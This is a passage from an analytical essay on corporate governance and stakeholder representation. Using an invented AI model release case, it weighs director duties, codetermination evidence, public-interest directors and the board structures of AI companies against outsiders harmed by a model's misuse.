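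As Baumfield notes, Freeman later disavowed the idea that the fiduciary duty to shareholders should extend to all stakeholders. The PBC statute makes a similar compromise. It requires directors to balance everyone's interests but makes them fiduciaries only for the corporation and its stockholders. That avoids Marcoux's conflict of loyalties, but it also means that nobody owes the operators anything they could enforce.

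### How the weights decide the result

Suppose the company in the invented case is a PBC whose directors conscientiously try to balance the four groups' interests. Even if they agree on every gain and loss in the original table, they still have to decide how much a point for one group counts against a point for another.

| Weights | A: release to all | B: vetted users first | C: hold back | Best option |
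|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All groups equal | 4 | 6 | 0 | B |
| Owners count three times | 24 | 18 | 0 | A |
| Operators and small organisations count four times | −32 | −3 | 0 | C |

A director could defend any of these weightings. Owners might count for more because without their money there would be no model to release, or operators and small organisations might because they never agreed to take a risk and can't easily protect themselves. Equal weights are simple, but they are also a choice, and the total they produce depends on how the directors divide people into groups. If the directors treated power companies and hospitals as two groups with a loss of nine points each, a general release would total −5.

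Moderate weights can change the result. If all other weights stay at one, a general release wins once the owners' weight exceeds 1.5. Holding the model back wins once the operators and small organisations count more than three times as much as everyone else.

Directors can get the same effect by adjusting their estimates. If they put the operators' loss at six points instead of nine, a general release scores seven and a vetted one scores six, with equal weights. No one can measure that loss before the release, so a board that prefers the general release can rely on the more optimistic expert. A court would probably not overturn that choice.

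The duty to balance therefore permits all three options, so it gives the operators little to rely on. It may still have some influence, because a board that refused to consider the operators would be in breach, and directors who have to discuss them may learn something that changes their minds.

### Managers with many goals

The economist Michael Jensen (2001) thought this kind of freedom was fatal to stakeholder theory. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, he argued that nobody can maximise several things at once without a rule for how much of one to give up for another. Managers who must serve every group without such a rule cannot make a reasoned choice, and nobody else can tell whether they have done well. Self-interested managers benefit most from this, because they can excuse any failure by saying that it served some group. Jensen wanted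 managers to attend to all the company's stakeholders but to settle trade-offs by choosing the option that would most increase its long-run market value.

In *Econometrica* in 2001, Jean Tirole defined corporate governance broadly, as the design of institutions that make managers take account of stakeholders' welfare, but he saw a problem of measurement. A share price, though noisy, gives some indication of how well managers have served shareholders. There is no comparable measure of how well they have served employees, customers and neighbours together. A chief executive who wants to run a larger company can say that an expensive acquisition will save jobs, and that claim is hard to disprove.

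American history gives this worry some support. Gelter's *Taming or Protecting the Modern Corporation* compares debates in the United States, France and Germany. In the United States, where shareholders were scattered and managers powerful, arguments about stakeholders tended to protect managers from investors trying to hold them to account. In France and Germany, where large shareholders often dominated companies, reformers used similar arguments to restrain those shareholders. A broad duty may therefore do more good in a company with a controlling investor than in one whose shareholders already have little control over managers.

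Under Jensen's own standard, directors can defend either a general or a vetted release as good for shareholders in the long run, because they can't observe how a release will affect the company's value in ten years. The business judgment rule protects them either way. Market value also omits harm to others that doesn't lower the company's own value. If the operators can't sue, lobby or embarrass the company, Jensen's rule favours the general release even though the vetted one has a higher total.

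A company with several goals can also limit its managers' discretion over trade-offs by adopting a rule in advance. For example, it could refuse any option expected to make a group lose more than five points, and let directors pursue the owners' interests within that limit. In the invented case, this excludes the general release, in which the operators lose nine points, but allows the vetted release, in which the small organisations lose exactly five. An outsider could check whether the directors had followed the rule, but the directors would still control the estimates. Whoever set the limit could also change the result, since a limit of four points would exclude both releases and mean holding the model back.

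### What directors obtained in company sales

Bebchuk and colleagues studied how directors use their freedom to help other groups when they sell a company. In these sales, directors negotiate a written contract, and anyone can read afterwards what they asked for. The researchers looked at deals between 2000 and 2019 in which a private equity firm bought a public company for at least $50 million, adjusted for inflation, while a constituency statute was in force. They excluded states that let companies opt in or out, and buyers that already held 20% or more of the target. This left 110 deals in 17 states. For each deal, they read the acquisition agreement and the documents sent to shareholders before the vote.

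Private equity firms borrow heavily to buy companies and reward managers for financial returns, so employees have reason to worry about a sale. Bebchuk and colleagues cite research which found that employment in listed companies fell by 13% relative to comparable firms in the two years after such a buyout. If directors cared about employees, a sale was an obvious time to ask for something on their behalf.

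They were able to bargain. The median time from first contact with the buyer to a signed agreement was more than five months, and in 44% of the deals another bidder made an offer. Shareholders received a median premium of 25% over the earlier share price. The executives of the median company together made about $13 million on their shares and options, plus $8 million in payments such as severance. Its outside directors together made about $8 million on their shares.

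| Term or outcome | Share of the 110 deals |
|---|---:|
| Price improved during the negotiations | 78% |
| Buyer committed itself to keep the chief executive or another top executive | 33% |
| Pay and benefits protected for a time for staff whom the buyer kept | 68% |
| Limits on firing employees | 3% |
| Pledge to keep the headquarters where it was | 8% |
| Pledge to continue local investment or philanthropy | 4% |
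| Protection for customers | 1% |
| Protection for suppliers, creditors or the environment | 0% |

Elsewhere, Bebchuk and colleagues count five deals with some provision about continued employment, which would be closer to 5% than 3%. The difference hardly matters, because employees could not enforce the provision in any of the five. In 94% of all the deals, the agreement expressly denied employees and other third parties the right to enforce any term that benefited them. Pay protections lasted about a year on average and did not stop the buyer from dismissing people. The only protection for customers was a promise to respect an existing privacy policy.

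The sale of the food company Heinz shows how little a buyer's pledges could protect employees. The buyers promised to keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh and to continue local philanthropy. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts in the United States and Canada, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. The executives had received about $179 million in job-related payments, in addition to what they made on their shares.

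Bebchuk and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Directors might have been unsure what the statutes allowed, feared that courts would follow *Revlon* anyway, needed to please the shareholders who had to approve the sale, or absorbed a professional culture that puts shareholders first. The researchers rejected all of these and concluded that incentives were the better explanation. Directors and executives own shares, so they gain from a higher price, while a promise to keep workers on makes the company less valuable to a buyer and may lower the price.

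The study has no comparison group of deals in states without constituency statutes. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that they don't need one to show that the statutes failed, because the deals contained almost no protection that the statutes could have caused. This is a good answer for the contracts, but the study could not detect directors who used a statute to turn a buyer away, since a sale that never happened leaves no agreement to read. Bebchuk and colleagues think that such directors would normally have negotiated protections instead of giving up a profitable deal. That is plausible when the protections are cheap, but if a buyer's whole plan depends on closing a factory, the board can protect the workers only by refusing the deal.

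It is also uncertain how far the results apply to decisions other than sales. Many of the people who negotiate a sale leave soon afterwards, whereas directors who release a product usually stay and will need the goodwill of employees, customers and regulators. They therefore have more reason to be careful, at least towards groups that can make trouble for them. The constituency statutes also only permitted directors to help, whereas PBC directors have a duty to balance competing interests. But only shareholders can enforce that duty, and in a sale they too would usually prefer a higher price.

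The study is discouraging for the infrastructure operators. The directors who were negotiating had explicit permission to protect their companies' employees but rarely did, even though the employees' unions had campaigned for these statutes. People with no connection to the company have little reason to expect better from permission alone.

### Would a different kind of manager do better?

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita had already made a broader case against relying on managers. In August 2019, the chief executives of more than 180 large companies had signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business association, committing them to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders. The statement included no method for resolving conflicts between stakeholder groups and no means of enforcing the commitment.

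Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that chief executives and directors have reasons not to help other groups beyond the point where it also benefits shareholders. As Bebchuk and colleagues summarise the argument, accepting stakeholder governance would do harm by protecting managers from shareholders' oversight and by raising false hopes that reduce the pressure for laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment.

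The company-sales study supports the claim about managers' behaviour, but it does not test whether companies' promises delay legislation, which would require evidence about legislators and campaigners. A company's promises might even help campaigners by giving them a standard to quote back at the company. Still, anyone who wants the infrastructure operators protected should ask whether a sympathetic board is taking the place of a law that would bind every company selling such models.

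The economist Colin Mayer is more hopeful about managers. He had described directors as trustees for everyone involved in a company, and Bebchuk and colleagues cite him as defending the idea that such "intrinsic trusteeship" can replace outside regulation. In his reply, *Shareholderism Versus Stakeholderism* (2021), Mayer argued that Bebchuk and Tallarita had posed a false choice. He argued that a company should commit itself to a purpose, which for him means solving people's problems profitably and not profiting from causing them, and that its ownership, accounts and executive pay should support that purpose.

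The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bebchuk and Tallarita's critique applies to managers under existing incentives, and Mayer wants to change those incentives. The dispute is about whether a company can reliably change them, which Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, they criticised schemes that tie executives' pay to environmental and social targets.

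In the invented case, the company could make its chief executive's bonus conditional on no power grid or hospital being attacked with the model. She would then have a personal reason to prefer the vetted release, whatever she thought of the operators. But somebody has to choose that target over one based on sales, investigate whether an attacker used the model, and resist pressure to relax the terms when a competitor releases first. In an ordinary company the board does this, and the operators cannot vote on its members.

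## What happens when non-owners choose board members?

If the infrastructure operators can't count on directors other people choose, they could ask to choose one themselves. Few companies have let outsiders do this, so most of the evidence concerns employees, who elect board members in many European countries. Companies where employees hold a minority of the seats pay and invest about as much as other companies, or slightly more. There is no comparably good evidence about boards where non-owners can outvote shareholders.

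### How German employees elect directors

Germany has the best-known system of codetermination. Its stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, monitors them, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The supervisory board also takes part in the most important decisions, and company charters often require its approval for investments above a certain size.

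The employees' share of supervisory board seats grows with the size of the company (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). The coal and steel industries have their own rule.

| Company | Employees' seats | Who wins if each side votes together |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 employees | None, apart from some older stock corporations | Shareholders |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One-third | Shareholders |
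| More than 2,000 employees | Half | Shareholders, through the chair's casting vote |
| Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Half | Neither side |

Employees elect their board representatives by secret ballot, usually directly. The works council, a group of employees elected to represent a workplace's staff, organises the election. Most or all of the representatives must work for the company, although unions can nominate outside candidates in larger companies. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) describes how these representatives have the same standing on the board as the shareholders' representatives. Employees choose these board members and can replace them, so the system passes both of Pitkin's tests for direct representation.

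In companies with more than 2,000 employees, shareholders and employees have the same number of representatives on the board, but the shareholders' side has more power. If the board can't elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' representatives choose one. When a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote. On a board of twelve, six employee representatives who oppose a plant closure therefore lose by seven votes to six.

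Shareholders have no casting vote in the larger coal, iron and steel companies. An extra board member, whom both sides must support, can break a tie, so shareholders have to persuade this person or an employee representative to get their way. The rule dates from 1951, when industrialists' collaboration with the Nazi regime had weakened their position. Many owners also preferred sharing control to the nationalisation they had seen in Britain.

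Most votes on German supervisory boards are reportedly unanimous. This may be because employee representatives win concessions before the vote, or because they see no point in opposing a decision they can't stop, and we can't tell which from the vote count alone.

Works councils have power over a narrower range of questions, but employers can't outvote them on some of those questions. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021), a review of the research, explains that these councils share decisions about working hours, leave and technology that monitors employees' productivity. They can also veto a dismissal they consider unwarranted, and the employer must then go to a labour court to override them.

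### What the 1994 reform showed

It is hard to tell what effect employee directors have by comparing companies that have them with companies that don't. In Norway, workers who join a company with employee directors earn more and have steadier pay. But these companies are also larger and more unionised, and such companies tend to pay better anyway.

A political compromise in Germany allowed a better comparison. Until 1994, stock corporations of any size had to give employees a third of the supervisory board seats, unless they were small and owned by a single family. The government wanted to abolish this rule for corporations with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. In late May they agreed to abolish it only for new corporations, with a cutoff of 10 August. Older corporations had to keep their employee directors and could not escape the rule by reincorporating.

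Jäger and colleagues compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check whether a difference between older and younger corporations reflected only their age. Founders had only weeks to react to the compromise, and the researchers found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to avoid employee directors.

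| Outcome | Estimated effect of one-third employee seats | Precision |
|---|---:|---|
| Pay for comparable workers | +0.4% to +2.3% | Compatible with no effect |
| Output per worker, after the cost of bought-in goods and services | +2% to +8% | Compatible with no effect, and with a large one |
| Fixed assets per worker | +56% to +80% | Probably positive, but the size is very uncertain |
| Employees' share of the company's income | −3 percentage points | Compatible with no effect |

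The simplest comparisons rule out an effect of employee directors on pay larger than 4%. Employee directors also didn't help workers get more of the proceeds when their company did well. A company that produced 10% more per worker than another paid its workers about 0.7% more, whether or not employees sat on its board.

The German corporations with employee directors had, if anything, more fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and patents, than those without. This result bears on the main economic argument against codetermination, which is that it discourages investment. If a company buys an expensive machine that it can't easily sell, employees with enough power can then demand a larger part of the earnings. Owners who foresee this may not buy the machine. In 1979, Michael Jensen and the economist William Meckling predicted that codetermination would have this effect on a national scale,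 leaving a country with less capital, higher unemployment and lower incomes.

The size of that difference is uncertain because the estimates vary widely. Jensen and Meckling's supporters could also argue that managers were expanding their companies for their own benefit, at shareholders' expense. Jäger and colleagues found no fall in profits, but their data did not include dividends or the market value of the companies. Most of the corporations they studied were also small. Fewer than 7% of the newer ones ever reached 500 employees, so the results provide little evidence about the boards of very large companies, where employees hold half the seats.

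### Finland, France and less favourable findings

In 1991, Finland gave employees a right to representation in firms with at least 150 workers. Employers and unions had disagreed about what form this should take, so the law let each firm negotiate its own arrangement. If a firm and its employees can't agree, the employees can claim 20% of the seats on the board of directors, the supervisory board or the management group, and the firm chooses which body. These representatives can't take part in choosing managers, setting managers' or workers' pay, or dealing with strikes.

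Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms above and below the threshold, before and after the reform. By the spring of 1992, four-fifths of firms with 150 to 199 employees had introduced representation or planned to. Output per worker rose by about 7% relative to smaller firms. The share of workers who left each year for unemployment or other non-employment fell by two percentage points, or 14%. Workers were about as likely as before to leave for another job, which suggests that their jobs did not become much more attractive. Pay rose by about 1.6%, which was borderline statistically significant, and profit margins did not change.

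Finland was in a severe recession during these years. Employees may be more willing to accept painful measures short of dismissal when their own representatives have seen the accounts, so the effect on job losses might be smaller in better times.

Most firms in the Finnish study did not give employees votes on the board. They usually consulted them through an advisory council, and employee representatives told the researchers that their role was to improve communication and cooperation. The clearest gains in this research therefore come from a system that mostly fails the tests for direct representation. This gives the infrastructure operators a reason to value regular access to the company's plans even without a vote. But a software company has less reason to listen to the operators than a Finnish employer has to listen to its employees, because employees' cooperation affects the employer's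 output and the operators' cooperation matters much less to the software company.

Jäger and colleagues also review less favourable evidence. Kim, Maug and Schneider found that employees of German companies with near-equal boards had better protection against layoffs but earned slightly less. Some researchers found that works councils in Germany and shop-floor representatives in Finland reduced hiring, so protecting existing staff may make it harder for other people to find work. Other research on German works councils, however, found faster employment growth. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid compared large listed German companies and found that investors valued those with near-equal boards less highly than those where employees had a third of the seats.

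Comparisons across the 2,000-employee threshold are weaker evidence than the 1994 study because companies on either side differ in size and can cross the threshold in either direction. But they cover larger companies and stronger employee representation, and they suggest that shareholders may bear a cost that the 1994 study could not detect.

The review puts most weight on studies of the German and Finnish reforms, and Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer helped write both those studies and the review. Research by other people on a different country is therefore useful. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) examined the French mandate of 2015, which required firms with more than 1,000 employees to include employees on their boards. Jäger and Schoefer describe the results as similar to those from Germany and Finland, even though relations between employers and workers are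 more hostile in France.

With Shakked Noy, they also studied around ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They found no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or income per person, or on labour's share of national income. The estimates are imprecise, so moderate gains or losses are still possible.

### Why minority seats reveal little about control

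Jäger and Schoefer give three explanations for the small effects. Laws usually give employees a minority of seats, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workplaces already involve employees informally. Unions, collective bargaining and labour law may have dealt with many of the problems employee directors would otherwise address.

The first of these explanations makes it risky to predict the effects of majority control from the effects of minority seats. Suppose a board has nine members, and employees and shareholders each vote as a group. Employees lose every disputed vote if they have three or four seats, but win every one if they have five. A researcher who compared boards with no employee directors to boards with three would observe the effects of information, persuasion and goodwill, but not of the power to decide.

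Investors would also behave differently under employee control. When shareholders can always outvote employees, investors have little reason to fear that employees will use the board to demand more of a new machine's earnings. Jensen and Meckling's prediction might therefore hold under employee control even though it failed for one-third representation. The hope that employees would use their power to win much higher pay or safer workplaces might also come true.

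The German coal and steel industries come closest to a test of equal power, but the evidence from them is old and limited. Using average wages for whole industries, Jan Svejnar (1981) found that wages rose by 6% after the 1951 law. Other changes that affected coal and steel differently from other industries at the time could explain some of this increase. Because both sides have to resolve any deadlock in these companies, studying them cannot show the effects of giving employees a majority.

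The studies of pay, investment, productivity and job security also do not measure harm to people outside the company, and this gap matters more for the infrastructure operators. Employees may well side with shareholders on questions about such harm, since their jobs depend on sales, so a board with employee directors could approve the general release unanimously.

### Can groups with unlike interests share control?

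A board that gave seats to operators and clinics as well as shareholders would have to settle more disagreements than a German supervisory board does. Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that such disagreements are a major drawback of sharing control. When the people who govern a firm want different things, they spend time bargaining, may choose an option that is bad for the group as a whole, and can manipulate how the group makes decisions.

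Hansmann pointed out that firms that workers own and run tend to have workers with similar jobs and interests. Partners in a law firm are the standard example. Firms in which investors and workers share control equally are rare, and he thought the difficulty of making decisions collectively helped explain this.

The invented case shows how serious the problem can become. Suppose the owners, the infrastructure operators and the small organisations each hold three of the nine board seats, and each group votes together. The customers have no seats, but they rank the options in the same order as the owners.

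| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | General release | Vetted release | No release |
| Infrastructure operators | Vetted release | No release | General release |
| Small organisations | No release | General release | Vetted release |

The general release beats the vetted release by six votes to three, because the small organisations side with the owners. The vetted release beats releasing nothing by the same margin, with support from the owners and operators. But the operators and small organisations prefer releasing nothing to the general release, so whatever the board chooses, a majority would rather have something else.

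The order of the votes then decides the result, so the person who controls the agenda can have more influence than any of the groups. A chair who wants the general release can first ask the board to choose between the vetted release and no release. The vetted release wins, then loses to the general release. If the chair instead starts with the two kinds of release, the general release beats the vetted release but then loses to no release, and the company holds the model back.

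This difficulty depends on what the groups want. If the company offered to run the model for the small organisations, and that made the vetted release their first choice, two of the three groups would prefer that release to every other option, and the problem would disappear without any change to the board.

*Shareholder Democracy and the Curious Turn Toward Board Primacy* (Hayden and Bodie, 2010) questions the assumption, common in arguments for letting only shareholders vote, that shareholders all want the company to make as much money as possible. A founder may want to keep control, a pension fund may want a steady income, and an investment fund may own shares in a competitor. A fund that owns both the AI company and several power companies might prefer the vetted release to the general one. If differences within a group are a reason to deny it the vote, that reason applies to shareholders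 too.

Hayden and Bodie also object to giving directors more independence from shareholders' votes, which some scholars, including Blair and Stout, propose in response to the diversity of shareholders. In Hayden and Bodie's view, this confuses how closely a board should follow its electors with who those electors should be. Someone who thinks frequent elections make boards short-sighted could support longer terms for directors while also letting employees vote. Removing shareholders' influence without giving anyone else a vote leaves the board with no good way to learn what people affected by the company want.

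Hayden and Bodie's argument weakens the claim that shareholders are uniquely fit to vote, but it does not show that adding more groups is easy. Most shareholders still have a common interest in the share price, and dissatisfied ones can usually sell. Operators and owners have no common measure like the share price. Hayden and Bodie conclude only that scholars should investigate treating other groups more like shareholders.

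Hansmann's supporters can also ask why companies don't adopt shared control voluntarily if it works. Blount (2015), in *Creating a Stakeholder Democracy under Existing Corporate Law*, argues that American companies could already share control, for instance through share classes, although stock exchanges' rules on voting rights and independent directors limit how listed companies can do it. Blount considers several reasons why such companies are rare, including legal complexity, shareholders' reluctance to give up control, and the possibility that shared control works less well.

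Jäger and colleagues describe other explanations. Owners may refuse to share power because they would get less of the company's earnings, even if the total grew. Some arrangements may work only if every company adopts them. For example, a single company that makes dismissal difficult may attract the applicants who most fear dismissal. German law also prevents small stock corporations founded after the 1994 cutoff from voluntarily giving employees elected seats on the supervisory board.

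The rarity of shared control is even weaker evidence against seats for outsiders. In the invented case, the owners do best from a general release, so they would have no financial reason to give the operators a vote, however much the operators stood to gain. Voluntary adoption can show which arrangements benefit the people who offer them, but not which would reduce harm to everyone else.

### Directors for the public

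In 1962, the United States Congress tried to give the public a place on a company's board. The Communications Satellite Act created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a privately owned company that would run a satellite network with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies that held shares elected six of its fifteen directors, other shareholders elected six, and the U.S. president appointed three with the Senate's consent.

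The two blocs of shareholders on this board had six votes each, so the president's three appointees could decide the result whenever the blocs disagreed. A group with three of fifteen votes can normally achieve little alone, but it may have real power if the owners are divided. German employee representatives with a third of the seats would also have more influence in a company whose shareholders elected rival factions to the board.

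But it is hard to say whom the three directors appointed by the president to COMSAT's board represented. The act did not instruct them to speak for telephone users, taxpayers or the government, or give them different duties from the other directors. Citizens who disliked their decisions could vote against the president, but few people would base that vote on how a satellite company was run. By Pitkin's tests, these directors did not directly represent the people the company affected. They were closer to the appointees of a trustee body, with the president as the trustee.

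Reformers proposed wider use of public-interest directors in the 1970s. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the legal scholar Christopher Stone suggested that very large companies should have "general public directors", whom a federal agency would nominate. Companies that repeatedly broke the law, or whose industry posed a particular danger, could have "special public directors" responsible for that problem. A special public director at the invented AI company might deal only with attacks on infrastructure.

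Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman proposed a different plan in *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976). Shareholders would elect all nine directors, but each director would oversee a particular area, such as employees' welfare, consumer protection or the environment. Because shareholders would still choose the consumer director, this was a form of representation through managers, with a clearer division of labour. Gelter treats the book as an exception to the American pattern of stakeholder arguments that protect managers, because it also called for government regulation.

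These proposals avoided having to organise elections among people with no fixed membership. A company already has a list of its employees, and in Germany the works council can run the vote. Customers are harder to organise. One proposal that Blount cites, by the legal scholar David Yosifon, would let consumers vote in corporate elections. Such a system would need to specify whether a business that spends a million dollars gets the same vote as someone who pays for one month, and to prevent a competitor from buying products just to influence the result.

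An electorate of people who might be harmed is even harder to define. Power companies and hospitals could register to elect the operators' director, but their customers and patients would also suffer if an attack succeeded. A hospital's managers may worry most about the cost of repairs, while its patients may worry most about whether it can treat them. An electorate of everyone who might need a hospital would be almost the whole population, and a government appointment may then be more practical than an election. If only organisations can register, the best-organised ones will probably choose the director.

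### Whom does an elected director serve?

Elected directors don't act for the people who elect them the way a lawyer acts for a client. In Germany, employee representatives owe their fiduciary duty to the corporation, as Jäger and colleagues note. These representatives may argue that avoiding layoffs is good for the company, but they may not harm it just because employees would benefit. The directors in Evan and Freeman's proposal would also have had duties beyond the group that chose them.

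This duty is easier to reconcile with employees' interests if the company's interest means more than its shareholders' returns. German and French lawyers developed the idea that a company has interests of its own. Gelter thinks the idea has had little practical effect, but it at least lets an employee representative oppose shareholders without being disloyal. A Delaware director has less freedom to do so because she owes her duties to stockholders as well as the corporation.

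A company can reduce these conflicts by excluding elected directors from decisions in which their electors have an opposing interest. Finland excludes employees' directors from decisions about pay and strikes. Employees may find this tolerable, because unions can bargain about pay separately and the board decides many other things that affect them. But exclusion would make a director useless to the infrastructure operators, because they want one only to influence the release of the model, and that is the decision in which their interests conflict with the owners'.

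Secrecy rules can also stop directors from warning the people they represent. Suppose the operators' director learns at a board meeting that the company plans a general release in three weeks, and that the model easily finds flaws in a control system that many power grids use. If she tells the operators, they can start repairs. But a leak could help a competitor or alert attackers to the flaw, and directors generally have to keep such information within the company. German law imposes the same duty of secrecy on the representatives of employees and shareholders.

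If their board member stays silent, the operators can't learn in time what the board intends to do. They could still vote her out, but they may never find out whether she opposed the plan, so they would lack the information they need to decide well.

The board could agree in advance on what she may disclose. For example, it could let her warn named security staff at the power companies, who would promise to use the warning only for repairs, and publish each director's vote after the release. The warning would help protect the grids before the release, and the published votes would let the operators judge her afterwards. However, the other directors would have to agree to both rules, and they would have most reason to refuse when they expected the operators to object.

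## How do AI companies differ from ordinary firms?

Like families who live beside a chemical plant, the infrastructure operators in the invented case are at risk from a company they have no dealings with. AI companies share this problem with some older industries, although the law does less to solve it for AI. AI companies differ more from ordinary firms in who controls the board. At OpenAI a foundation appoints the directors, and at Anthropic a trust elects most of them. The people a model might harm do not choose the foundation, the trust or the directors.

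### The case for protection without a vote

A common argument for leaving non-owners off the board is that they have other protection. Oliver Williamson, whom Freeman and Evan were answering in 1990, thought that workers, lenders and suppliers could protect themselves through contracts. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made a related argument in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). On this view, people who deal with a company can negotiate terms, leave if those turn bad, and rely on legislation for the rest.

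Easterbrook and Fischel also argued that shareholders have the best incentives to vote well because they are the residual claimants, who receive whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Suppose a company takes in 100 and owes 90 in wages, bills, interest and taxes. Its shareholders keep the remaining 10. If a good decision raises income to 105, they gain 5, and if a bad one lowers it to 95, they lose 5.

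This works only if the 90 includes every cost. If the good decision also causes 20 of damage to people the company owes nothing, shareholders still gain 5, but everyone together loses 15. Courts can correct this by making the company pay for the damage, but shareholders have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they invested.

That limit matters for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn another $10 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of doing $3 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $30 billion, three times the gain. Even if courts always held the company responsible, shareholders could lose only the company's value, so their expected loss would be about $5 billion. Their expected net gain from the release would be about $5 billion.

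Insurance could narrow the gap, because an insurer pays the victims and so has a reason to demand precautions. But according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic has warned investors that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident because the damages could be so large.

### An employee, a customer and a stranger

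How well the three protections work depends on a person's relationship with the company.

| Person | Contract | Exit | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Sets pay and notice, but rarely how the company uses its models | Easy while competitors are hiring | Employment law |
| Paying customer | Negotiable for large buyers, standard terms for small ones | Possible, but expensive for a business that has built its software around one model | Contract and consumer law |
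| Stranger whom someone harms with the model | None | None | Can sue after the harm |

An AI company's employees are better protected than most workers. Many have scarce skills, and together they can pressure the company by threatening to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did during the 2023 dispute over its chief executive. But their contracts do less to protect their interest in what the company does with its models. A researcher who thinks a release is reckless can resign, and the company may still go ahead with it.

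Customers vary more in how much influence they have. Anthropic has told investors that it expects to depend on a limited number of customers, so the largest can bargain over price, reliability and who pays if something goes wrong. A clinic with a monthly subscription can only accept the standard terms or cancel.

Anthropic's suppliers fit Williamson's argument best. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on the company's final prospectus, reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but in shares with no general vote. Suppliers' contracts with Anthropic set when it can draw on their financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. A supplier with terms like these can manage without a director on the board.

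People who have no dealings with an AI company have little recourse when someone uses its model to harm them. Suppose an attacker uses a released model to shut down a hospital. To recover its losses, the hospital has to find out which model the attacker used, show that the developer owed it a duty of care, and persuade a court that the developer's carelessness, as well as the attacker's crime, caused the damage. Attackers hide their tools, and the developer can argue that another company's model would have found the same flaw. The hospital also can't put pressure on the developer by taking its business elsewhere, because it was never a customer.

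The threat of damages does sometimes matter. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Lawyers and officials obtained this agreement after Meta had for years resisted activist minority shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. But children who use Meta's products have a traceable connection to the company, whereas the hospital has none, and the money came years after the concerns arose.

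### What chemicals and drugs have in common with AI

In 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. Most of the victims were in the stranger's position. They had no contract with the plant's owner as employees or customers, no cheap way to move away, and no say in how it ran the plant.

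Medicines are a mixed case. A patient can refuse a drug but usually can't judge whether it is safe. Drugs can also harm people who never took them. Thalidomide injured children before birth, and heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect people who weren't taking any. As in the invented case, the danger from antibiotic resistance comes from other people's use of a product.

Governments dealt with these dangers mainly through regulation, without giving strangers seats on boards. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. After Bhopal, Congress required companies to tell local communities and emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they stored. American chemical companies also set up community advisory panels, a form of consultation.

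This history supports Hansmann and Kraakman's view that outside law should protect people other than shareholders. If a regulator had to approve powerful models before release, as it does drugs, the infrastructure operators would have much less need for a director. In late 2026, American federal law did not require such approval. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get approval before releasing a model.

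Regulating models is harder in some ways than regulating medicines or factories. A drug trial can estimate how often a medicine causes a side effect, but the harm from a model that finds software flaws depends on how quickly attackers and defenders learn to use it. A manufacturer can recall a drug, an operator can close a plant, and an AI company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't retrieve the copies.

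The strangers whom an AI company puts at risk are also harder to find. Most people at risk from a chemical plant live near it, so someone could hold an election among everyone within a set distance, but a hospital at risk from an AI model could be anywhere in the world. Strangers therefore have a stronger reason to want a say in an AI company's decisions, but it is harder to organise one.

### Who elects the directors

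Some AI companies have tried to reduce shareholders' influence over these risks by changing who controls the board.

| Company | Who elects directors | What duty directors owe | Which non-owners have a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company in Delaware | Shareholders, usually with one vote per share | To the corporation and its stockholders | None |
| Alphabet and Meta | Shareholders, with extra votes for founders | To the corporation and its stockholders | None |
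| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | To balance returns, affected people's interests and the mission, but to consider only the mission on safety and security | None |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four, and a general vote in which the founders have a majority elects three | To balance returns, affected people's interests and the public benefit | Employees other than the founders, on limited matters |

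Ordinary companies often pay directors partly in shares, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Directors then have a financial reason to please shareholders, besides wanting to keep their seats.

Alphabet, Google's parent, is also a Delaware corporation, but some of its shares carry ten votes each, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of those. Meta has a similar class of shares, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the company's votes, according to Benzinga. The other shareholders can't outvote him even if they all agree.

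A founder with that much power could choose a vetted release without worrying that disappointed investors would replace the board, or choose a general release and ignore everyone who objected. The infrastructure operators still cannot choose or remove anyone. At most, they have representation through managers, and it depends heavily on the founder's views.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

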